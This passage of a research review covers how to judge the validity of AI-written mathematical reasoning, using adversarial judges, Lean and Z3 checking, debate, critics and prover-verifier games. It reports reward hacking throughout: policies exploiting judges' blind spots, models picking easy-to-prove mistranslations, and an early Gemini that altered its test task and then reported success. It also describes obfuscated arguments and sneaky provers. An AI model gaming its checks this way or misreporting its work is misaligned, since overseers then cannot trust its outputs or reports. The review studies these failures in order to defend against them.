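The opponent lost a point for leaving a step correct, so it couldn't succeed just by rewording valid mathematics. Half of the judge's training examples were correct steps. The others came from current and earlier versions of the opponent, so that the judge would still catch older errors. On a problem about rolling a die, the opponent at first miscounted the odd faces. Later, it took a simple average of probabilities when the problem needed a weighted one, a much subtler mistake.

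A program checked whether each altered step was wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This avoids using another language model, but the program could mislabel a valid step that uses a different method. The judge might then learn to reject unfamiliar methods.

Juneja and colleagues used the resulting judge to train Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems. They compared the judge with a final-answer reward and with a process reward model trained without an opponent.

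| Training reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarially trained judge | 86.8% | 58.6% |

Training on a judge's scores improved accuracy here, unlike in the runs by Tiwari and colleagues. The opponent can't fully explain the difference, because the ordinary process reward model improved accuracy too. Gemma was also a larger policy that could already solve most of the MATH-500 problems, so training had many more good solutions to reinforce. The accuracy scores count only final answers, so they don't show whether flawed positives became rarer.

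The team gives one example of a flawed positive that their judge caught and the ordinary one missed. The solution cancelled a common factor and then set *x* to 1, where that factor is zero. This is invalid if the question asks for the expression's value at *x* = 1, but legitimate if it asks for the limit as *x* approaches 1, in which case rejecting the step would be a false rejection. For example, (*x*² − 1)/(*x* − 1) has no value at *x* = 1, but its limit there is 2. The paper describes the answer as correct, which suggests that the question may have asked for the limit.

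The judge also often failed to notice when a solution used a theorem without meeting its conditions. It accepted one solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that applied Jensen's inequality to a function without the required shape. This gap is serious because neglected conditions were the most common kind of flawed positive that Mang and colleagues found. Juneja and colleagues think the judge had few such errors to learn from because their opponent, an 8-billion-parameter model, had trouble producing them. When they tried larger models, enlarging the opponent helped more than enlarging the judge.

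## Can machine-checked proofs replace the judge?

Policies learned to exploit their judges' oversights partly because those judges were reading ordinary prose. A proof assistant accepts only a formal language, much like computer code, in which every statement has one exact meaning. Asterisk's *automating math* gives Lean, Coq and Isabelle as examples. Formalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematics into such a language.

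Most recent work uses Lean. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, and people can export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*). A language model can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel will still check every step of the result.

### What the machine checks

Here is a short statement with its proof, in words:

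- **Statement:** For every whole number *n*, if 3 divides *n* × *n*, then 3 divides *n*.
- **Proof:** 3 is prime. A prime that divides a product divides at least one of its factors. Both factors here are *n*, so 3 divides *n*.

The second sentence of the proof is Euclid's lemma, which a Lean proof would take from Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. The lemma applies only to primes, so Lean also requires a proof that 3 is prime. The student argument that left the lemma out would fail unless the author or one of Lean's search tools supplied it. Lean ignores any commentary around the steps, so fluent writing would not help an argument pass.

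Lean also doesn't accept a true claim without a valid justification. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows an unfinished proof that no fraction multiplied by itself gives 2. One line says that the fraction's numerator and denominator have no common factor. This is true of a fraction in lowest terms, and many human markers would have accepted the line, but Lean has underlined the reason given for it in red.

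But Lean can't tell whether the statement is the one its author had in mind. A person still has to read it.

### Statements that are too easy to prove

Suppose someone wants to formalise the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and writes:

*For every n there is a number p such that, if p is prime, then p is greater than n.*

Choosing *p* = 4 satisfies this statement for every *n*. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition after "if" is false, and logicians count the whole conditional as true. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't establish anything about how many primes there are. The statement sounds right, but it should have said that *p* is prime *and* greater than *n*. With the same mistake, a formal version of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, could be proved in one line.

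A mistranslation can also turn a true theorem into a false statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version can't be proved and can be refuted in one line.

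These slips matter for training because a model that writes both the formal statement and its proof can earn reward by choosing a translation that is easy to prove. The statement therefore has to come from someone the developer trusts. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes having a person check the question while the verifier checks the answer.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

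Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was the best-known early system to use a proof assistant this way. It learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether Lean accepted them. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Avigad (2026) recalls the excited headlines about this success in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof couldn't benefit from mistranslating them into easier ones.

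*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to logic problems stated in ordinary language, using a method called PROOF-R1. Each problem gives the premises in both English and logical notation, along with several possible answers. The model first reasons in free prose, then lists its steps. Each step has a conclusion in logical notation, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, and the name of the rule it uses.

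A program called Z3 then looks for a situation in which everything the step depends on is true but its conclusion is false. If no such situation exists, the step is valid. In the paper's example, Alex is an engineer but not a manager. From the premise that managers have access, a model might wrongly infer that Alex has none. Z3 would reject this step because Alex could have access for another reason, such as being an engineer. Later steps can't build on a rejected one.

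A step earns 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if it doesn't follow, 0.3 if it follows but names the wrong rule or adds nothing new, and 1 if it passes every check. The training algorithm compares this score with the recent average for steps using the same rule, since some rules are harder to apply. It also gives credit for a right answer, but only to steps that the answer depends on. A valid but irrelevant step can still earn the step score, so the design doesn't rule out padding. The smallest increase in length was in one model whose responses averaged 354 tokens before this training and 355 after, compared with 836 after training on answers and format.

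The results for that model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, were as follows.

| Training | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit the named rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 18.9% |
| Imitation of verified proofs | 66.4% | 19.9% |
| Reward for answer and format | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| One reward for the whole proof, using Z3 | 62.6% | 15.2% |
| PROOF-R1 | 70.2% | 41.2% |

Much of the rise from 18.9% to 41.2% may come from better labelling. To count, a step must name the right rule and depend only on premises and on steps that also passed. The share of steps that follow logically, whether or not they meet those conditions, rose by only 2.5 points. A stronger model, GLM-Z1-9B, improved more clearly, with its share of steps that follow rising from 82.6% to 95.0% and its accuracy from 71.8% to 89.3%.

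The fourth row is a warning to anyone who thinks a perfect checker is enough. That method gave full reward only if the answer was right and every step passed, and the model ended up with fewer valid steps than before training. Perhaps it wrote too few fully valid proofs to learn from. (Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the method themselves, because its inventors hadn't released their code.)

The checker itself looks very reliable. Replacing Z3 with any of three other programs, including Isabelle, left the published rates unchanged. GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of 1,957 steps without seeing Z3's verdicts and agreed with Z3 on 1,952. Checking also added little time. With it, 100 training steps took 2.73 hours, compared with 2.64 hours for the answer-and-format reward.

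PROOF-R1 avoids the translation problem because the premises are already formalised. But it leaves the model's free prose unchecked, so a user could still find a bad argument there.

### What Lean now covers

Formal checking now extends to advanced research mathematics. According to Xena's post, Anthropic has formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is one of the longest in mathematics.

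In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. A single counterexample refutes the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The proof used only Lean's standard axioms and had no placeholders for missing arguments. The Lean theorem doesn't cover the further claims in OpenAI's six papers, such as the claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

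The Lean proof also doesn't cover the main argument of the lead paper. It counts objects called monopoles, while the lead paper uses Khovanov homology. Morrison, who helped develop the ideas behind the Khovanov homology approach, was delighted to see it used, but wrote in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that without a Lean proof of that approach, "maybe it is nonsense". The conjecture is false whether or not the Khovanov homology argument is valid.

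*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows a similar mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's earlier proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". The paper also proves that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it doesn't establish how often a good translator fails on ordinary papers.

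Because of this mismatch, developers can end up judging outcomes again. If a model writes an explanation and a separate Lean proof, and both earn full reward whenever Lean accepts the proof, the explanation can contain an unjustified step without losing any reward. Lean's check shows that the formal proof is valid and the conclusion is true, but nobody has checked the explanation that people will read.

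### Who reads the definitions?

Time used to be the main obstacle. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, cites a historical figure of 40 hours per textbook page, compared with 17 hours for OpenAI's entire Navier–Stokes verification. The first figure is human labour and the second is presumably machine time, so they aren't directly comparable, but the change is still very large. Rechecking can also be quick. The blog Shape of Code reports that independent researchers verified the 470,000 lines of that proof in between 212 seconds and 15 minutes. But the 13-million-line Fermat proof exhausted the memory of Buzzard's computer, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

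Reading the statement can now be more work than checking the proof. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 crucial lines, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of its most unusual groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably leave the list of groups incomplete, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This reasoning works for the classification, but it would fail for the mistranslated claim about primes, where the mistake made the statement trivially true.

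Sometimes a reader can easily see that a paper's Lean code doesn't prove its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena's post, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper concerns a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

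OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That fits the idea that formal checking prevents such mistakes. But about 45% of the papers had some Lean code, so three chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

### Could a model cheat the checker?

The LessWrong post *Lies, damned lies and proofs* (2026) argues that people who want to train models on formal proofs trust the tools too much. Its example of a back door is a setting in the proof assistant ACL2 that makes it accept a user's claims without proof, so the user can "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Agda, another proof assistant, had 9 open and 74 closed reports of bugs that let someone prove a falsehood, which can then be used to prove anything. Lean also had such a bug in 2026.

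The post also describes an early version of Gemini that changed its task. It had to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program, but it corrected the program first and then reported that the program passed.

One reply to the post was that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort, not from anything fundamental, and a later comment pointed to a new Lean checking tool designed to resist hostile input. The post's writers work on making such checks secure. Their objection is strongest for training, where a policy that happens to find a bug in the checker gets rewarded for exploiting it again. But such a bug is easier to deal with than a learned judge's bias toward certain phrases, because someone can fix the bug and recheck all the old proofs.

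Developers also need to check proofs for unfamiliar axioms. Rute (2025) estimated on a Lean users' forum that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A developer can simply refuse to reward any proof that adds one.

### Proofs that nobody learns from

A valid proof can still be useless to its readers. One of OpenAI's October papers argues that the Partition Principle, a century-old statement about comparing the sizes of sets, does not imply the axiom of choice. Karagila has worked in this area for over 15 years and had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution. After a brief look, he found the paper "unclear, muddled", with odd terminology and lemmas he wouldn't expect to see there (*OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, 2026). He could normally see the strategy of a paper in his field by skimming it, but not this one. He also declined to read the Lean code,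 which was enormous and in a language he barely knew.

Karagila's complaint is that OpenAI left specialists to do the work of understanding the theorem. He didn't identify a mathematical error, so his complaint is not evidence against the theorem. A month later, Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, reported that most people he had talked to were in no rush to read the papers.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification*, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. By a strict standard, he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Readers arguably rely on authority for most published mathematics too, since few of them check the proofs, but they can check a proof that has been published.

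One answer is for mathematicians to explain the proof afterwards. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that mathematicians write an academic account to accompany each of Axiom's Lean proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, see interpreting AI-generated results as part of mathematicians' future work. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects the October results to lead to many new ones once people understand the ideas in them.

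Machine-checking proofs doesn't teach a model to explain itself. If the only reward is for proofs that Lean accepts, a clear proof earns no more than an impenetrable one. A developer who wants clear explanations has to reward them separately, which means bringing back a judge of prose that tends to favor fluent writing even when the reasoning is invalid.

### When the premises are in dispute

Formal checking helps less when people disagree about the premises. Suppose a model reasons that antibiotics help patients with strep throat, that this patient doesn't have strep throat, and that antibiotics therefore won't help. A program could reject this for the same reason it would reject the inference about Alex, since the patient may have another bacterial infection. But if the model had assumed that antibiotics help only against strep throat, the argument would be valid and the program would pass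 it, so someone with medical knowledge would have to reject the premise.

Legal disputes are often about what a word covers, such as whether a park's ban on vehicles includes bicycles. A formal version of the rule needs a definition of "vehicle", and whoever writes that definition decides the case before the proof checker runs. Policy arguments have the same problem with words such as "fair" and "affordable", and they also depend on forecasts that nobody can prove.

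Physical systems raise a related problem, described in the LessWrong post. A proof that a nuclear reactor's control software is safe has to assume something about how the reactor's temperature behaves. A more detailed assumption may still be wrong, and it makes the theorem statement longer and harder to review.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their logic problems leave out ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and much of what people mean without saying it. Formalising a medical or legal argument would at least force its author to list the premises. A program could then check what follows from them, but people would still have to judge whether the premises are true.

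## Which judging protocols would catch invalid arguments?

Judges who read ordinary language must evaluate the prose explanations and disputed premises that formal checkers can't. A developer can change what those judges see and what they must write before giving a verdict. Experiments support several such changes, although most of them measured right answers rather than valid arguments.

### Withholding the answer key

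A judge who knows that an answer is right may check the steps less strictly, just as people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. To prevent this, the developer withholds the answer key until the judge has recorded a verdict on the steps. The judge still sees the solution's own answer.

Model judges respond to hints of this kind. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved its contents. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false pre-screening note, which it treated as an expert's opinion and deferred to. It rejected the run with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave 0.99. This was a false rejection, but a tick beside the final answer could cause a false acceptance in the same way.

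Telling judges to ignore a hint may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores affect the scores a model gives. The paper tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning with one model on one task, and neither reduced the effect. Both papers concern hints from earlier evaluations rather than answer keys, so the case for hiding the answer key rests partly on analogy.

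Some judges will be too weak for withholding the answer key to help. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that can't tell if an answer is right can reliably judge the reasoning, which usually takes more skill. Withholding the key also removes evidence, since a wrong answer shows that the solution contains an error.

The developer can use that evidence afterwards to test the judge. Suppose 100 solutions turn out to have wrong answers, and the judge passed the steps of 30 of them. The judge missed a fault in nearly all of those 30, so its false acceptance rate is about 30%. This estimate requires no expert labels, though the flaws behind right answers may be harder to spot. When the task is to prove a given statement, the developer could mix in some false statements so that judges can't assume the conclusion is true.

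### Writing down the warrants

Readers miss many invalid steps because they never ask what would justify them. A protocol could require judges to write the warrant for each step and then decide whether that warrant is true. The best evidence that this changes how people read comes from self-explanation training, which teaches students to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines or things they already know.

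Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) tested self-explanation training in three experiments at Loughborough University, reported in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*. In the first, they randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates to about 20 minutes of training or to reading about the history of mathematics. Everyone then studied a proof, commented on it line by line and took a comprehension test. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of nearly one standard deviation (*d* = 0.95). The trained students gave about twice as many explanations based on definitions or theorems that the proof didn't state (6.0 against 3.2).

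They made fewer comments such as "OK, this makes sense", which the researchers didn't count as explanations. A judge who writes "this step is correct" beside every line makes the same kind of comment.

The second experiment tracked students' eye movements, with usable data from 28 students. After training, students moved between lines more often than the control group, as mathematicians do, and scored 7.56 out of 10 on the test, compared with 5.56 for the control group. The third experiment took place in ordinary lectures, with 107 students and a 15-minute booklet. The benefit was smaller (*d* = 0.41) but had mostly lasted when the researchers tested the students on another proof 20 days later (*d* = 0.35).

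These tests measured how well students understood valid proofs, so they don't show that trained readers reject more invalid ones. But Hodds and colleagues argue that students often miss errors because they don't read thoroughly, and the training addresses that directly. *Self-Explanation Training for Mathematics Students*, by Alcock, Hodds and Inglis, provides the booklet under a licence that allows adaptation, so a company could cheaply try it with its annotators.

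The proof in the first experiment shows what a written warrant can catch. It proves that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The proof constructs a number that leaves remainder 3 but has only prime factors that leave remainder 1. This is impossible, because

$$(4a+1)(4b+1) = 4(4ab+a+b)+1$$

so multiplying numbers that leave remainder 1 always gives another such number. Weber's trap needs the same warrant with 3 in place of 1, and anyone who writes that version down can see that 3 × 3 breaks it.

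It probably matters who writes the warrants. Hodds and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students who studied a proof with recorded explanations remembered less than students who read the plain text, perhaps because they had less reason to think for themselves. If the policy supplies the warrants, it may also learn to write plausible ones. But a judge who supplies them can end up repairing the argument. The judge should mark which warrants the author stated and which the judge added, then decide whether the intended reader could be expected to supply the added ones.

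The main drawback of full written warrants is the time they take. Selden and Selden note that checking a proof is often much longer and more complex than the proof itself. For most training runs, a developer would have to reserve them for a sample of responses or for steps that a faster judge has marked as doubtful.

### Making a rejecting judge find the fault

A judge can reject an invalid proof for a bad reason, so another protocol requires the judge to identify the faulty step and a second checker to confirm that the fault is real. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a model as the second checker. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this requirement.

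They collected 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, choosing ones on which an automatic judge gave inconsistent verdicts. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those that a small correction would fix. Many earlier datasets, including that of Lightman and colleagues, stop at the first mistake, which in a long proof may be a slip in notation. A model then compared each judge's explanation with the experts' notes, and its assessments agreed with human evaluators' 96.7% of the time.

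| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for a sound reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. These models date from roughly the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a benchmark that checks only verdicts would miss this problem in any model.

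Kong and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter judge in two ways. It rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs in a held-out test when they rewarded only its verdicts, and 72.1% when they also rewarded its explanations. Both versions accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the improvement is a few proofs at most.

A judge who rejects a proof has to explain why the fault breaks the argument, because a proof can have a real fault and still be valid. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Requiring this explanation makes rejecting a proof more work than passing it, which could lead tired or badly trained judges to pass everything. Requiring a written justification for acceptances too would even out the work.

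### Eight readings that must all agree

If a judge catches a flaw only some of the time, several readings should catch it more often. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only when eight separate readings all accept it, a rule they take from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). If each reading independently rejects a proof with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* readings rejects it is

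$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of catching the flaw in an invalid proof. Eight readings will catch it 98% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid proof, eight readings will reject that proof 34% of the time. Other rules give different compromises:

| Reject the proof if | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
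| The only reading rejects it | 40% | 5% |
| At least 1 of 8 readings rejects it | 98% | 34% |
| At least 2 of 8 readings reject it | 89% | 6% |
| At least 5 of 8 readings reject it | 17% | Under 0.01% |

A majority vote is the worst of these rules for catching the flaw, because most readings miss it. Requiring two rejections looks like the best compromise here, but all of these figures assume that errors are independent across readings.

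In practice, repeated readings by the same model are not independent. Before Kong and colleagues required all eight readings to accept a proof, their judge rejected 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. If those are the rates for a single reading, eight independent readings would have rejected almost every invalid proof but accepted only 19% of the valid ones. With the rule, the judge rejected 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones, so the eight readings evidently reached the same verdict on most proofs.

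To see how shared blind spots produce this result, suppose the judge can never catch half of all flaws and has an 80% chance of catching each of the others on any reading. One reading still catches 40% of flaws on average, but eight readings now catch only about 50%, and more readings would add almost nothing. This also limits false rejections. If the 5% rate comes from the judge always rejecting the same one in 20 valid proofs, eight readings still reject only 5%.

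Using different models as judges should help if they miss different flaws. Kong and colleagues compared the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 and a much weaker model accepted. Faulty reasoning and structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for 88% of GPT-5.5's misses and 84% of the weaker model's. The two models may share a weakness, or these may be the most common errors in the collection.

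The readers should also work separately. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) compared ways of combining several judges' opinions on scientific and technological claims. When panels of similar judges discussed a claim, correct minorities gave up their answer more often than wrong minorities adopted the correct one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Weighted voting raised human judges' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved the accuracy of model panels, even larger ones.

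A flaw that only one judge reports may still be real, so it should be checked. One way to combine these results is to collect the verdicts separately, then pass any reported flaw to a fresh judge without saying how the others voted. Eight readings take eight times as much work as one, but a developer could skip the remaining readings once a flaw is confirmed.

### Planting known errors during training

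A judge that was reliable before training may not stay reliable as the policy changes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's verdicts as rewards, and used the correct answers only to monitor the run. With a single judge and no other safeguard, the reward kept rising while the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers less and less closely, and the policy's accuracy eventually fell.

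When there is no answer key for validity, the developer can create known cases. Experts take valid arguments that the policy has recently written and break a step in some of them. The developer mixes the intact and broken arguments into the judge's ordinary work so the judge can't tell which items are tests. If false acceptances rise, the developer pauses the run and retrains or replaces the judge.

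Testing a judge on more broken arguments gives a more precise estimate of its false acceptance rate. If it accepts 10 of 100, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 18%. Accepting 40 of 400 narrows the range to about 7% to 13%. People should write some of the errors in the test arguments, since model-written errors can be easier to catch.

Planted errors test the judge only on the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. Kenton and colleagues could check every solution the policy wrote, including any that exploited a weakness they hadn't anticipated. To get some of that coverage for validity, experts would also have to regularly read a sample of the policy's highest-scoring arguments.

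### Questioning the author

A judge can also ask the author to explain a doubtful step. Barnes and Christiano describe a version of this called cross-examination in *Debate update*, a report on debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters sometimes made an ambiguous claim and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To counter this, the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when the claim was made. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked. Saving such a copy is easy when the debater is a language model.

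Unrestricted questioning has done little to improve judges' accuracy in experiments. It allows vague questions, which a persuasive author can answer persuasively. Carro and colleagues had human judges question a single model that argued for one of two answers, right or wrong. The judges' accuracy was 51.3% beforehand and 48.8% afterwards. In preliminary tests for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy.

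A more pointed test applies the argument's pattern to a case where the conclusion is false, as when 4 replaces 3 in the student's argument about multiples of 3. This works outside mathematics too. Suppose the argument is that a drug works because every patient who recovered had taken it. Every patient who recovered had also drunk water, so the same pattern would prove that water cures the disease. Whoever defends the argument then has to name a relevant difference, such as a comparison with patients who didn't take the drug, and the judge can check whether the original argument included it.

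Someone has to find a suitable false case, which takes some skill. It remains unclear how often judges would use this test well.

### Adding a critic

A developer can have a second model look for objections so that the judge doesn't have to find the right one unaided. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the same setup without the critic.

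In three of five combinations of models, the critic lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about level. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the solution less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

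Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less work. However, these tasks had checkable answers. A critic can show that a program is wrong by giving one input on which it fails. No such input exists for a right answer with invalid reasoning, so the critic would have to explain what is missing from the argument.

Kenton and colleagues used critics in training. One copy of the policy wrote a solution, another criticised it, and the judge's verdict rewarded one copy and penalised the other. The judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer checker supplied the reward. It then stayed near its peak instead of declining.

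In early runs, the critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but also prevented more detailed explanations. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment ruled on the final answer, not the reasoning, so a critic who found an invalid step behind a right answer could win only if the judge got the answer wrong. To discourage invalid arguments for right answers, the developer would have to ask the judge whether the argument is valid and check the judge's rulings against expert labels.

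People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for model judges varied; GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Each debate was about which of two claims was true, so this study didn't test whether judges catch invalid arguments either.

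### Flaws that nobody can find

Critics can't help a judge if they can't find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, though neither could locate the error. They call these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Tests show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it must be prime. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably say which could also factor the number.

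In the physics debates, the debater picked a claim that would be true if their answer were right, and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater then assumed this claim and repeated the process. After many rounds, the argument contained several false claims, but neither side knew which ones. Checking steps at random seldom helps. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it.

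If a protocol requires the judge to locate a fault before rejecting an argument, the judge would have to pass every obfuscated argument, and training would reward the policy for writing more of them. Asking for more detail may not be practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version in which people could check every step may be far too long to write out.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) puts the burden on the argument's author instead. The author, called the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims, and an opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument has a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can give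 low probabilities that the prover can't reliably dispute, and the prover loses.

The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those where small changes to the probabilities of the parts have a large effect on the conclusion. Long proofs can easily be this sensitive. For example, if a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of this sensitivity. The result is purely theoretical so far.

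### Training the author to be checkable

The last approach changes the policy's writing to make flaws easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model only to get right answers to grade-school problems, and its solutions became hard to follow. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

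Their alternative was a game between a large model that wrote solutions and a much smaller one that checked them. The large model earned reward for convincing the checker of right answers in its helpful role and of wrong answers in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trained a new checker on solutions from both roles. Over several rounds, the checkers became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. The flaws in the sneaky solutions became subtler, which could make those solutions useful as planted errors. People also seemed to find them harder to judge, though that result comes from a pilot study with design problems.

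The helpful solutions were right less often than those of a model trained only on answers, about 60% compared with 80% according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. To avoid this loss, they trained one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. In a test with small models, 57.0% of the solver's solutions and 56.9% of the rewritten ones were right, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

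Both teams counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right. The helpful role would therefore earn full reward for cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and the checker would learn to accept that solution. To train for validity, the game would also need sneaky solutions that reach right answers through invalid steps, and someone would have to label them.

The table groups the protocols by how far researchers have tested them.

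| How far tested | Protocol | Result | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training a policy | Critic with a word limit (Kenton and colleagues) | Judge stayed accurate for longer | Judge ruled only on answers |
| In training a policy | Prover-verifier game (Kirchner and colleagues) | People checked solutions faster and more accurately | Fewer right answers; labels ignored validity |
| In training a judge, and a policy in DeepSeekMath-V2 | Checking reported faults (Kong and colleagues) | Slightly more invalid proofs rejected | Expert notes; can't handle flaws nobody finds |
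| Only as evaluation | Eight readings must all accept (Kong and colleagues) | Rejections of invalid proofs rose from 77.0% to 85.0% | Eight times the computing; shared blind spots |
| Only as evaluation | Planted errors | Measures a judge's errors on known flaws | Needs a steady supply of new errors |
| Only as evaluation | Unrestricted questions to the author (Carro and colleagues; Elasky and colleagues) | No significant gain | Extra exchanges |
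| Inferred from studies of people | Written warrants (Hodds and colleagues) | Better understanding of valid proofs | Much longer reading time |
| Inferred from studies of people | Withholding the answer key | Believable conclusions made people more lenient | Judge loses some evidence at first |
| Inferred from studies of people | Same pattern with a false conclusion | Exposes the gap in a student's argument | Someone must find the false case |
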